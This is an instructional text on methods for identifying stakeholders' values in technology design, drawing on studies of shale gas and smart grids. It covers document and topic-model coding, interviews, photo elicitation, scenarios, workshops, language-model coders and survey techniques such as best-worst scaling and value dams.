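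Milchram and colleagues give an example from their newspaper study, a remark about whether smart meters would be cheaper: "Possibly for […] the energy companies. For tenants is it a setback." A coder might work through it as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Energy companies may gain, and tenants will lose |
| What makes this good or bad? | The costs and the benefits go to different people |
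| Which definition fits? | Distributive justice: a fair distribution of costs and benefits |
| Is the remark for or against the technology? | Against |
| Whom does it concern? | Tenants and energy companies |

The remark doesn't mention justice or fairness, and a coder could also have filed it under economic development, where Milchram and colleagues put other complaints about cost. Distributive justice is the better label because the remark compares two groups. The researchers also recorded who made each statement and whom it affected, so that they could later see which groups shared a concern.

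Coders sometimes need a passage's context to identify the values behind it. One argument in the Dutch debate, that shale gas exploration uses large quantities of drinking water, appears to be about conserving a resource. Dignum and colleagues added distributive justice as a second label after they went back to the sources and saw that people had raised the argument while discussing the regional water supply and the equal distribution of industrial risks. Reading for context finds values that a keyword search would miss, but it can also lead coders to attribute values that the writer did not have in mind.

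### Checking the coders

The usual safeguard is a second coder. In the newspaper study, a second person checked all the coding and the two discussed their disagreements. This catches slips, but someone who has already seen a label is more likely to accept it than to come up with it independently. Dignum and colleagues sought outside confirmation by giving their definitions to people from industry, government, research and non-governmental organisations and asking them to match values to 47 arguments. On average, participants chose at least one value similar to the researchers' own for 38 of the 47. This is encouraging, although one match was enough even when the researchers had given an argument two labels.

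When coders work independently, researchers can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people labelled 1,000 short Russian texts. Two of them read each text and chose its most prominent value from a list of ten. They agreed on 62.4 per cent of the texts, even though they had definitions and examples to work from. If people picked evenly among ten values at random, they would agree about 10 per cent of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.58. A single reviewer also makes choices that another reader would dispute, but without a second set of labels nobody can see which ones.

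### Two energy debates

Shale gas is natural gas from deep layers of rock. Companies release it by fracking, which means pumping in fluid to crack the rock. Dignum and colleagues began with documents that the Dutch government, its energy advisers, industry and non-governmental organisations published between May 2010 and November 2013. They collected 97 arguments, 41 for shale gas and 56 against.

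They report nine values behind these arguments. Six concern the gas and its effects: international stability, resource durability, environmental friendliness, aesthetics, health and safety, and welfare. The other three, accountability, distributive justice and procedural justice, concern the rules and how authorities make decisions.

The main finding is that supporters and opponents of shale gas appealed to the same values. On environmental friendliness, supporters argued that shale gas could reduce carbon dioxide emissions cheaply and quickly, while opponents replied that a fossil fuel cannot be sustainable. On distributive justice, supporters wanted landowners to share in the profits, while opponents called such payments bribery. The two sides disagreed about how to interpret these values and which norms should follow from them, so a team that only listed the values would have seen a consensus.

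The evidence for shared values is weaker than this suggests. In the study's appendix, only one of the 41 supporting arguments is labelled distributive justice and only one is labelled procedural justice. The latter argument is that mining regulations will ensure safe drilling, which looks more like accountability by the study's own definitions. Broad definitions also make agreement easy to find, because two sides can hardly avoid sharing a value that covers both carbon emissions and salt in the soil. But the practical advice that a reviewer should record how each side interprets a value, as well as its name, is still sound.

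Milchram and colleagues coded 75 Dutch and 71 British newspaper articles on smart grids, published between 2006 and mid-2017, and found 18 values in the Dutch articles and 13 in the British. Economic development accounted for 69 per cent of the British statements about values but 35 per cent of the Dutch ones. The Dutch articles mentioned privacy more often than any other problem, most probably because the smart meter law had stalled over it and newspapers covered the dispute at length.

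The choice of newspaper also mattered. Popular papers tended to be critical of smart grids in the Netherlands but were mostly positive in Britain, so a company that read only the British ones would have been unprepared for the criticism in the Dutch market.

### Tracing values through thousands of texts

People can code a few hundred articles by hand, but not the tens of thousands that a field produces over several decades. A keyword search is fast but unreliable, because authors can write about privacy without using the word, and "private" may refer to ownership. An alternative is a topic model, a statistical program that looks for words that tend to occur in the same documents. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and a researcher names it.

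De Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021), in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*, use anchor words to steer the program towards values. To find a topic for sustainability in 21,731 articles on nuclear energy, they first used only "sustainability" as an anchor, but the topic also picked up words such as "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" improved the topic but narrowed it to green electricity. It left out 293 articles that used words such as "sustainable", including one about managing resources. They then switched to synonyms such as "durable" and "renewable", and the topic no longer left out any article with the main sustainability words.

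One model found sustainability in energy policy articles from the 1970s, although authors did not use the word until the late 1980s. By 2020 the topic appeared in more than 40 per cent of the articles. For four energy technologies, efficiency and economic viability nearly always came up before safety and security, and justice became visible only in the last decade. Designers therefore have reason to look for moral values before the literature on their technology mentions them.

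The model can find values that a text does not name, but this is also a weakness, because engineers who describe a technique that can serve a value may not have had that value in mind. De Wildt and colleagues illustrate the model's ability with an article on combining the readings of many smart meters, which the model assigned to privacy. They defend the label because combining readings is a recognised way to protect households. But the article's abstract never mentions privacy. It presents the method as a way to plan the network, predict demand and recover every meter's reading, and recovering individual readings could even harm privacy.

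Such errors may be worth tolerating in literature searches. *A comprehensive approach to reviewing latent topics addressed by literature* (De Wildt, Chappin and colleagues, 2018) reports that topic models combined with groups of related words gave a more complete overview of work on energy justice than keywords did. A person can then read the articles and discard the irrelevant ones.

### Language models as coders

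Language models can apply a coding manual sentence by sentence. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, tried this on 1,500 short survey answers, a task much like coding documents. They measured agreement with kappa. On a sample that two people had coded, it was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and model. On the full set, it was 0.51 between human and model. By this measure, the model did about as well as a second person, though agreement was not especially high in either case.

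The numbers should be read with some caution because the main coder had seen the model's results before coding the full set and thought they had made her more alert to one value, obedience. The second coder worked without seeing them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also asked a model to build its own manual as it read the answers. Its categories were useful at first but became too broad or redundant as it read more, and it rarely corrected them.

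In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, individual readers matched the label that two language models had chosen 78.1 per cent of the time, more often than they matched each other. Both readers of a text chose that label in 61.1 per cent of cases, almost exactly the rate expected if each reader independently missed it about one time in five (0.781 × 0.781 = 0.61). These results suggest that the models' label was usually the most natural reading. However, the same models helped construct the test, so its texts may be clearer than a newspaper article or a parliamentary hearing.

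A model may code text well even when it often disagrees with human coders. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three people and five models code teachers' messages to an AI platform using 72 labels about teaching. Overlap, measured as the number of labels two coders shared divided by the number either had used, averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. An expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing which was the model's, and preferred the human coding 51.5 per cent of the time and the model's 48.5 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study relied on a single expert and did not concern values, but it gives good reason to have someone judge the disagreements as well as count them.

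Models also tend to do worse on material that people find hard to code. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models coding descriptions of rituals did better on features that human coders agreed about. Even on synchronised singing, where people agreed almost perfectly, the models' average accuracy score was only 0.57 out of 1. Some of those models, such as Llama 3.2, were already old, and current ones would probably do better. It makes sense to have two people code a sample before they see any machine output, and to use the model on the rest only if it does well on that sample.

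### The argument from similarity

A team that takes values from studies of an older technology relies on an argument with three steps:

1. The new technology resembles the older one.
2. Certain values mattered for the older one.
3. Therefore, the same values matter for the new one.

The fact that a new technology resembles an earlier one doesn't show that the same values matter for both, because any two technologies are alike in some way. The argument also needs the premise that those values mattered because of features the two technologies share. Even then, it supports only the values tied to those features, and cannot show that the new technology raises no others.

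A document review can miss values that matter for a new technology, such as the smart meter. Like the meter it replaces, a smart meter measures how much electricity a household uses, but it also sends detailed readings to a central database, from which someone could work out when people are at home and which appliances they use. Research on justice in energy systems had dealt mainly with who gets energy, who pays and who takes part in decisions. These concerns also apply to smart meters, but Milchram and colleagues concluded that the idea of energy justice had to include privacy and data security too. A reviewer who compared the smart meter with the old one would probably have missed these two values, but would have found them immediately in studies of other devices that collect data at home.

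Comparing shale gas with conventional natural gas pointed to the right values but gave a wrong idea of how the public would react. The Netherlands had produced conventional gas for decades with little public opposition, and in 2010 two municipalities agreed without much difficulty to change their zoning plans for exploratory drilling. Supporters argued that shale gas was just natural gas, that fracking was nothing new and that the industry had managed the risk to groundwater for 50 years.

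Shale gas is the same fuel as conventional gas once it reaches the stove, but opponents pointed out that extracting it takes more drilling sites, with more chances of leaks and accidents. Public opinion also responded to events. In May 2011 an earthquake that fracking may have caused struck near Blackpool in England, and in September Dutch television showed *Gasland*, a film in which flames come out of a kitchen tap. A movement against shale gas spread across the Netherlands. A reviewer could have learned from the history of conventional gas that safety and the environment mattered, but not that people would stop trusting the industry to protect them.

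Another obvious comparison was the American experience with shale gas, which opponents used to warn of environmental damage. Supporters answered that Dutch drilling would go deeper and that Dutch rules were stricter. Each side accepted the comparison that suited it and listed differences from the other. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing several comparison technologies, listing the differences as carefully as the similarities, and asking which value each difference could affect. For an AI toy, studies of Hello Barbie are a good guide to privacy concerns because both toys record children, but a poorer guide to what a child might hear from a toy that can talk about almost anything.

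### Missing voices and misleading counts

Published studies are a selective record. Journals favour striking results, and researchers tend to study technologies that have already caused trouble. Milchram and colleagues searched only for journal articles in English. Of the 103 studies they examined, 54 did not treat moral values as a reason for accepting or rejecting smart grids. Participants in some of these studies may have had no moral concerns, but in others the researchers may not have asked about them.

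Public debate has similar gaps. Companies, ministries and campaign groups publish reports, and journalists quote them. Tenants, night-shift workers and people who do not speak the national language are mostly discussed by others, if at all. Reading more of the same newspapers will not fill these gaps, so a team should list the stakeholder groups before the review and note which of them never speak for themselves in the documents.

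Old documents can also define a value in an outdated way. De Wildt and colleagues give the example of refrigerators. Engineers once took safety to mean that the coolant could not burn, which favoured chemicals called CFCs. After CFCs were found to damage the ozone layer, governments banned them. Engineers returned to flammable coolants and redefined safety as a low risk of explosion, which was reasonable partly because modern refrigerators contain much less coolant. A team that copies a requirement from an old standard should find out why it was introduced and whether the reason still applies.

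Finally, the number of times a value is mentioned is a poor measure of its importance. De Wildt and colleagues warn that a value may appear more often in research because engineers have found new ways to serve it. In the review of smart grid studies, privacy appeared in nearly five times as many articles as justice. Yet distributive justice came up only in qualitative research, such as interviews and focus groups, so the low count for justice may partly reflect what researchers chose to measure. People also seldom write about a value they can take for granted. Health and safety made up 1 per cent of the value statements in the Dutch newspaper articles and did not appear in the British ones, but British households surely care whether their meters are safe.

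## Qualitative engagement: interviews, photographs, scenarios and workshops

Designers can fill some of these gaps by going to the people the documents leave out and inferring their values from what they say and do.

Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation of situated values*, describe a project where stakeholder engagement might have helped. A team developing a system to detect falls by nursing home residents had identified privacy as a value, so it replaced camera images with a virtual model of the room, which carers and relatives could watch. The team had overlooked the moral burden on people who could now check on a resident at any hour. Some residents might also have willingly traded privacy for safety. Pommeranz and colleagues call values as they apply in a particular setting "situated values". For example, someone who generally prizes privacy may have good reason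 to give some of it up in a particular setting.

### Asking for reasons

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on anything unexpected. In the value-oriented version that Friedman and colleagues describe, the interviewer first asks whether it is all right or not all right for the technology to have a particular feature, and then asks why. The judgement alone is of little use to a designer, because two people can reject the same feature for different reasons.

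Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who dislikes a video system that lets the family look in. Asked why, the person says they don't mind the family knowing about visitors but adds, "I just don't want them to know who is visiting." Asked why again, the person mentions a new friend who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a tension between reassuring the family and controlling what it learns, and the second shows that the person wants this control to protect their privacy. A designer who had stopped at "I don't like it" might have dropped the system, although a version that showed only that somebody was visiting could have satisfied everyone.

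Suppose an interviewer asks a bicycle courier what she would change about the app that assigns her deliveries, and she says she wants a pause button. When asked why, she says, "So I can stop for ten minutes without dropping down the list." The interviewer asks why she needs ten minutes, and she replies, "In winter I can't feel my hands, and then I can't brake properly." The interviewer now has a feature (the pause button), a norm (couriers should be able to rest without a penalty) and a value (her safety). The interviewer then asks whether an automatic break every two hours would do just as well. "No," she says. "I know when I need to stop." The interviewer can now add autonomy as a second value and rule out the automatic break, which would have served only safety.

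An interviewer can reasonably stop asking "why" once the person names something they want for its own sake, because pressing further may lead them to make up reasons they never had. Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software must do, also ask "why" to find the goal behind a task, and "how" to find the tasks that would achieve a goal. But Pommeranz and colleagues point out that a goal is not yet a value, since violating a value can be wrong while failing to reach a goal is not wrong in itself.

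Asking people directly what privacy or trust means to them tends to work poorly, because people use many concepts they cannot define. Friedman and colleagues advise asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. An interviewer can also describe two people who disagree about a system and ask whose view is closer to the interviewee's own, or change one detail of a situation at a time. In a study of online public records, researchers used this last technique to ask how comfortable people would be if others could search the records by state, city, neighbourhood, home address or name. The point at which someone becomes uncomfortable helps show what the person wants to protect.

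For *Charting the Moral Universe*, Hudson Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026) interviewed 20 experts on data graphics, including researchers, journalists and artists, for an hour each. They asked directly what makes a graphic or its designer good or bad, and approached values indirectly by asking about a project that had fallen short of the interviewee's moral standards and a dilemma from their work. In the transcripts they marked words that name a value, such as "effectiveness", and remarks that imply one, such as a liking for charts that take little time to read, which implies efficiency. They also marked conflicts, such as wanting to persuade an audience without seeming biased. From 1,185 passages they identified 68 values.

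### Photographs, diaries and probes

In photo elicitation, an interviewer and a participant talk through a set of photographs. The researcher can choose the pictures, but participants who take their own bring up things the researcher would not have thought to ask about. The photographs give them a particular object or event to talk about, which is easier than discussing an abstract value such as autonomy. Asking what is missing from the pictures also helps, since people cannot always photograph what matters to them.

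Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) argue in *Values as Lived Experience* that designers should begin with people's experience rather than a list of values. They draw on three studies that used photo elicitation. In the first, homeless people said it was important to stay connected to others and to control their identity. Staying connected is not among Friedman's twelve values. Identity is, but the list defines it as people's understanding of who they are, while a homeless person may care at least as much about how others see them. A designer who ticked "identity" on the list could easily have missed this difference.

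The second study was about radio tags, the small chips in products and cards that a scanner can identify from a short distance. Most of the values it uncovered were already on the list, so it is weak evidence that lists make designers overlook values. The exception was "being normal", which participants gave as a reason for not questioning the tags. If people keep quiet because objecting would make them look odd, a designer should not treat their silence as informed consent.

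In the third study, people associated housework with a work ethic and with togetherness. An engineer would probably see housework as a burden and design a machine to do as much of it as possible. For a family that cleans together on Saturdays, such a machine could take away something they value. This problem could fit under human welfare, one of the twelve values, but that label is too broad to alert a designer to it.

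Diaries let researchers follow people for days or weeks without being present. In a probe study, participants also receive tasks to complete, and a technology probe gives them a simple device to live with. The researcher looks for whatever people repeatedly protect, complain about or go out of their way to do, and asks about it later. But people forget to write things down, or write about events of little interest to the researcher. Experience sampling avoids this by prompting participants on their phones to answer a few short questions on the spot. This interrupts people, and the same questions soon become boring. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a field study in which showing participants charts of their own answers raised the response rate by 23 per cent.

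### Three methods with the same six people

Pommeranz and colleagues compared three ways of finding out what people value. Three women and three men, aged 24 to 53, spent a week photographing things important to them, taking at least five pictures from work and five from their free time. They uploaded the pictures to a website and labelled them in their own words. The day before the interview, they filled in the Portrait Value Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar each one is to themselves. It measures social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values. In the interview, participants explained each picture while the researcher interrupted as little as possible.

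The results for three of the participants show how far the methods could diverge.

| Participant | Questionnaire | Interview | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager, 53 | Hedonism, self-direction, benevolence, universalism | Fun, results, recognition, efficiency, health | Fun, results, proud, team spirit |
| University employee with small children | Self-direction, hedonism | Teamwork, organisation, health, challenge | Good teamwork, practical, close relationship to parents |
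| Business owner, 44 | Seven of the ten values, including power | Challenge, choosing his own projects, time with family | Mostly descriptions of the pictures |

Most of the questionnaire's values also appeared in the interviews and labels. The largest exception was universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature. It scored well in four of the six questionnaires, but only the manager said anything close to it in conversation, when he talked about being tolerant towards his children. His talk of results and recognition clearly concerned achievement, although that value had not ranked highly in his questionnaire. The business owner scored highly on power but never mentioned it.

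It is hard to say which method was right in these cases. A person who cares about strangers and the environment may still take few photographs related to either in a week. The overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to translate the participants' words into Schwartz's ten categories to compare the results. They counted "fun" as hedonism and "work-life balance" as self-direction. Someone else could have counted work-life balance as benevolence, since it often means time with one's family, and found less agreement.

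The interviews were best at linking a value to a situation. The manager had photographed a traffic jam, and only his explanation made clear that he enjoyed it as a rare chance to be alone and listen to music. The business owner had turned down two contracts, although he needed clients, because they did not fit his vision for the company. This choice is more informative about self-direction than a high score. Even so, few participants mentioned trade-offs or reflected on how values influenced their behaviour. They could easily say what mattered at work, but some could not connect it to any value. Four of the six also found the questionnaire difficult.

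Because the methods suited different people, Pommeranz and colleagues proposed a tool that combines several. On a phone, people would photograph an important moment, label it, record their feelings and say whether the situation was good or bad and, if they wished, why. On a website, they would think further about this material and discuss with designers whatever they chose to share. Counsellors, who help clients express their values, advised the team to avoid checklists and to break reflection into small, concrete steps. The team had built a first version of the phone app and some prototypes of the website, but had not tested whether the tool helped designers. The tool was also meant for direct stakeholders, and indirect stakeholders may see no reason to spend a week recording their lives for a product they will never use.

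### Stories, sketches and mock-ups

People find it hard to judge a technology that does not exist yet. A value scenario is a short story that shows a future product in use, including its effects on people who never chose it and what happens once it is widespread. Designers can write these stories to explore a problem before they meet any stakeholders, or ask participants to write them.

Friedman and colleagues reprint a scenario that researchers wrote about PhoneTracker, an imaginary app that lets parents read a teenager's messages and secretly switch on the phone's microphone. A father who trusts his 14-year-old son installs it after a colleague calls parents who don't use such tools negligent. He learns nothing bad about his son but a good deal about his son's best friend, and wonders whether to tell the friend's parents. The son finds out, and their relationship never fully recovers. The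 scenario shows how such an app could affect trust, respect and the privacy of the friend, who is an indirect stakeholder. In the study that followed, participants considered such an app first as parents who used it and then as parents whose child's friend had it.

When participants write the stories, they supply the details themselves. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who deal with them, to write about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wrote that he would record the police when they harassed him. A young woman explained that holding a phone, even a broken one, to her ear while hitchhiking made "a 'weirdo'" less likely to stop for her. Another young man doubted that phones helped at all, because people who call the police about a crime "might get beat up later for snitching".

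The stories show what safety means in these young people's lives, but not that they value it above anything else, because the instructions had already named safety. A designer might have suggested a button that calls the police, but two of these three writers had reason to distrust the police. The stories help to specify a value, as the hierarchies of norms and requirements do in conceptual analysis, but they start from an experience that most designers lack.

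Drawings can reveal differences that people would not put into words. When people were asked to draw a secure web connection, one drew information encrypted on its way between computers, and another drew a box around a particular place. Both might say in an interview that they value security, but they would look for different signs of it before typing a credit card number.

Mock-ups give people something to react to. Researchers who studied the security of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators showed patients models of ways to control access to the device. These included a bracelet with a password on it, a barcode tattoo of the password, and the same tattoo in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The models were deliberately crude so that patients would feel free to criticise them. If a patient accepts the bracelet but not the tattoo, the interviewer can ask why, and the answer may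 concern identity or dignity more than security.

### Watching and making

Observation can uncover values that people don't think to mention. In ethnography, a researcher spends a long time in a community, takes part in its daily life and talks to its members. Values are often easiest to see when a technology disrupts an established practice. Lisa Nathan's study of eco-villages, which Friedman and colleagues describe, found that email could conflict with one community's commitment to equal access to information, because some members had little money or little experience with computers. If residents had only been interviewed about email, they might have said just that it was convenient. Observation is slow and expensive, though, and people may behave differently when a researcher is present.

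In a participatory workshop, people design something themselves, and the researcher studies their choices and their reasons for them. Yoo and colleagues asked homeless young people, service providers and police officers to build a phone that would help keep homeless young people safe, using materials such as paper and clay. Once they had a first design, participants chose one of 11 stories from the earlier scenario study. They had to record any changes they would make to the phone in light of the story, or explain why none were necessary.

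This second step makes the workshop useful for finding values. A participant might include a feature in a clay model because it matters to them or because they have seen it on other phones. If they keep it after reading a story in which it causes harm, their explanation is likely to reveal what they care about. Designers can also use the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32, to prompt a group to consider topics such as indirect stakeholders or what happens when people use a product for a purpose its makers did not intend.

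Workshops favour people who are confident in a group, and employees might not criticise a system that their manager has ordered. Friedman and colleagues recommend letting people with little power contribute with as little risk as possible. A team could, for instance, interview them separately before the workshop.

### Role-playing games and language models

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, argue that people often cannot state their values, which take shape when they have to make a difficult choice. They propose observing such choices in a role-playing game and using a language model to interpret them. The result is a "moral profile", a page or so of prose about how a person makes decisions in one area of life, with no list or ranking of values.

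They tested the idea on digital privacy with ten people aged 21 to 66, in two groups. The players acted as themselves in a story about an online scam, with a researcher as game master. In one of the eight scenes, an elderly concierge asks for help setting up an email account and a safe password, and the players have to decide whether to spend time on him without knowing that he has useful information. Players kept a diary of their decisions and reasons, and could ask ChatGPT for advice. Afterwards, they compared the game with their own lives.

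The discussions often explained choices that would otherwise have been easy to misread. One player's refusal to report the scam to the police could have looked like indifference, but the player said it was because the authorities had not helped on an earlier occasion. Another player left the game early because it resembled a fraud they had experienced. That reaction is informative, but it is also a reason to be careful with realistic games.

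The researchers gave the diaries, field notes and discussions to a version of ChatGPT and instructed it to analyse them as an anthropologist would. One resulting profile describes a player who knew the risks of sharing personal data but gave in to urgency and pressure from the group. To check the profiles, the researchers asked the players ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a café flyer to get a discount, and had the model predict their answers. The model predicted 81 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 per cent without the anthropological material and 51 per cent, about chance, without any background on the game.

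This is a promising result, but it rests on 100 answers from ten people. The study compared only different set-ups of one model, so it does not show whether two hours of play reveal more than an hour's interview. Questions about privacy also usually have an obviously cautious answer, and the study did not check whether simply predicting that answer every time would have scored well too. Predicting what people do is also different from finding out what they value. The player in the profile gave away an email address and regretted it, so an accurate prediction of the same mistake would describe a weakness rather than a value.

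The model did worst with a player who had worked in law enforcement and seemed very knowledgeable. In uncertain situations this player left the decision to the group, so the game never tested that knowledge. Even with the anthropological instructions, the model predicted only six of the ten answers correctly. A human analyst who trusted the player's confident manner could have made the same error.

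Other researchers have dropped the game and used a language model to infer values from casual conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted with a model, which then estimated how important each of 19 values was to them on a six-point scale. Its estimates matched their questionnaire answers exactly in 30.1 per cent of cases and came within one point in 63.6 per cent. Two random ratings would fall within one point of each other about 44 per cent of the time, so the model did moderately better than chance. When participants compared the two results without knowing which was which, 75 per cent thought the questionnaire described them better. The model was at a disadvantage with values that never came up in the chat, and an interviewer who has only a week of photographs to discuss has the same limitation.

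### Small samples and leading questions

All of these methods give up breadth for detail. Six people can show that a traffic jam may be restful, but not how many drivers find it restful. A small sample can prove that a value exists and explain what it means to someone, but it cannot show that a value is absent and is a poor basis for saying which value matters most.

Who takes part can also determine what the researchers hear. Hudson Prock and colleagues sought out people known for their work on data ethics or with long experience of high-stakes projects, and asked them to suggest others. This suited their aim of learning from exemplary practitioners. But the study's 68 values are probably a poor guide to what matters to designers who make sales charts on a deadline and have never read a book about ethics.

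Interviewers influence answers through their questions, their reactions and sometimes just their presence. In the role-playing study, one researcher ran the game, played the other characters and took the field notes. De Ninno and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias, which they tried to reduce by having several researchers check the written records. Scenarios can also influence answers, since participants who read a story in which a tracking app ruins a family's trust will probably talk about trust. A team can find out how much the story affected the answers by giving other participants a version in which the app prevents an accident.

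### Would two analysts find the same values?

An analyst has to decide which value each interview remark concerns, for example that a remark about a pause button concerns autonomy. If these decisions depend mostly on who makes them, a design team could identify different values in the same interviews by hiring a different analyst.

In *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, Armstrong and colleagues (1997) asked six researchers to identify the themes in one focus group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes but "packaged" them differently. Such differences can greatly affect a design. Two analysts may both notice that couriers complain about breaks, but if one presents this as a health issue and the other as an issue of control, their design teams will build different things.

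A more recent test dealt with values directly. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, had six anthropologists, economists and investment specialists read 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Working separately, the experts marked the most prominent of Schwartz's values in each interview. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two coders:

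α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.389, so the experts disagreed about 61 per cent as much as they would have by chance. The readers of short texts in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* agreed more closely. A long interview touches on many values, and the experts had to decide which ones stood out. They therefore disagreed partly about which values were important, and may still have noticed much the same things.

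Agreement between coders also varies from one value to another. For *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), two researchers independently coded three interviews from a study of AI image generators. Their average kappa was 0.67, but it was 0.83 for familiarity and only 0.38 for aesthetics. Some codes occurred too rarely for their scores to mean much. If a team reports only the average, readers may not realize that its coders understood one of the values differently.

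Analysts who code interviews usually settle their disagreements by discussion. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports agreement before and after discussion for interviews about how engineers come to trust a documented argument that a system is safe. The analysts agreed on 71 per cent of the broad codes and 57 per cent of the detailed ones before discussion, and on 98 and 97 per cent afterwards. Some of this improvement must come from correcting slips, but some may come from one analyst giving way to the other. Agreement before discussion is therefore a better guide to what a different team would have found.

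Language models do not remove the problem. In Kostina and colleagues' study, the best of four open models came close to the experts at picking an interview's three main values, though it was worse at ranking them. All four chose security far more often than the experts did. Each model's answers also changed with the wording of the instructions, and agreement between those answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 on the same scale. These were fairly small models, and current ones may be more consistent, but a team using one should at least try several prompts.

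Some researchers see no need for such scores. Hudson Prock and colleagues had two people code the first six transcripts, discussed the differences, and then assigned each of the remaining 14 to a single coder. They did not calculate agreement because they wanted to capture the various ways people talk about ethics, and they expected their own perspectives to influence the result. This is a good argument when the task is to list values, because a second analyst who hears something different adds to the list, but it is a bad one when a team intends to count the labels and base the design on the most frequent value.

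The participants can resolve some of these disagreements. If one analyst thinks the courier's answers are about health and another thinks they are about autonomy, they can ask her. Pommeranz and colleagues planned their website partly so that designers could discuss their interpretation with the person who took the photograph. The courier may accept both labels or reject them. The analysts should keep her words next to whichever label they choose, so that the engineers can read what she said about her hands.

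## Quantitative engagement: surveys, rankings, choice experiments and public votes

An interviewer can learn that one courier values a pause button for both her safety and her autonomy. A company with 5,000 couriers also needs to know how many of them agree, how much pay they would give up for the button, and whether new couriers see it differently from experienced ones. It can find out through surveys, rankings, choice experiments and votes, but only about options someone has already listed. If its survey doesn't mention a pause button, the company may never learn that couriers want one, even from 5,000 replies.

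### Value questionnaires

The questionnaire that the six people with cameras filled in before their interviews measures ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) explains that Schwartz arrived at them by combining theory with ratings of importance from many cultures. Analysing the ratings produces a map on which two values lie close together if people tend to rate them similarly, and Schwartz's ten values form a circle on this map. Conformity lies next to tradition and opposite self-direction, because people who care a lot about following rules tend to care less about making their own decisions.

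People use rating scales differently. One respondent may give almost every value a 5 or 6, while another gives the same values a 2 or 3. Researchers usually subtract each person's average from each of their ratings, which leaves only their relative priorities. If the first person gives security a 6 and averages 5, and the second gives it a 3 and averages 2, both end up with a score of 1. However, the first person may really care more about everything, and the correction removes that difference.

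General priorities may still predict little about a particular technology. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) give an example from energy policy, where officials could ask residents to choose between security and self-direction, or between preserving the landscape and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues expect residents to find the second question easier and officials to find its answers more useful.

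To test the second part of this, they asked two graduate students with a policy background to rate how much knowing citizens' views on each value would help a policymaker. The raters did not know which list a value came from. Values drawn from residents' opinions about energy scored higher than Schwartz's in more than nine out of ten comparisons. For energy policy, Schwartz's values did no better than a list drawn up for COVID-19 restrictions. But there were only two raters, and they judged how useful the values seemed, not whether the values predicted anyone's behaviour.

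Some evidence also suggests that people's priorities change with the subject. In *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021), the same people ranked values once in general and once for eHealth apps. Some put the same values in a different order, and others chose completely different ones. The study was preliminary, but it gives a hospital good reason not to design an app around patients' answers to a general questionnaire.

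### Rankings and strong objections

Rating scales let people call everything important. Best-worst scaling prevents this by showing a few items at a time and asking which matters most and which least. Suppose a courier sees pay, safety, autonomy and privacy, and picks safety as the most important and privacy as the least. With two answers she has settled five of the six possible comparisons, leaving open only whether she prefers pay or autonomy. After many such questions, researchers can give each item a simple score:

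score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

If couriers saw safety 300 times and chose it as most important 150 times and as least important 30 times, its score is 0.4. The scores are only relative, so privacy could come last every time even if no courier would accept an app that recorded private conversations.

Friedman and colleagues describe a procedure called value dams and flows. The team first removes the dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. Among the remaining options, it favours the flows, which are those that many people like. Nobody has established how small the share of objectors should be, but projects have used roughly 7 to 10 per cent.

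The table applies a threshold of 10 per cent to invented answers from 200 couriers.

| Possible feature | Like it | Strongly object | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause button without a penalty | 76% | 2% | Build first |
| Live map that shows customers where the courier is | 68% | 12% | Drop |
| Weekly forecast of earnings | 55% | 3% | Build first |
| Public ranking of the fastest couriers | 31% | 24% | Drop |
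| Voice commands | 22% | 1% | Build if there is time |

The live map is the second most popular feature and would easily win a vote. But 24 couriers strongly object to it, perhaps because they don't want strangers to follow their movements. The team could drop the map or redesign it so that each courier can switch it off, and then ask again.

Researchers have used the procedure to choose features and rules for a software company's internal knowledge base, and to decide when a phone safety app should not collect data about teenagers. It also helped rule out some methods of securing pacemakers and defibrillators, which patients had seen as mock-ups. For that study, *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) interviewed 13 patients. One person is 7.7 per cent of a group that size, so a single objection exceeds a threshold of 7 per cent but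 not one of 10 per cent. With so few people, the team should look at why people object before counting how many do.

In a large sample, the threshold can fail in the opposite way. If only 14 of the 200 couriers (7 per cent) had objected to the live map, it would have stayed, even if those 14 included nearly all the women who work for the company. A team can guard against this by calculating the share of people who object within each stakeholder group as well as overall.

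### Choice experiments

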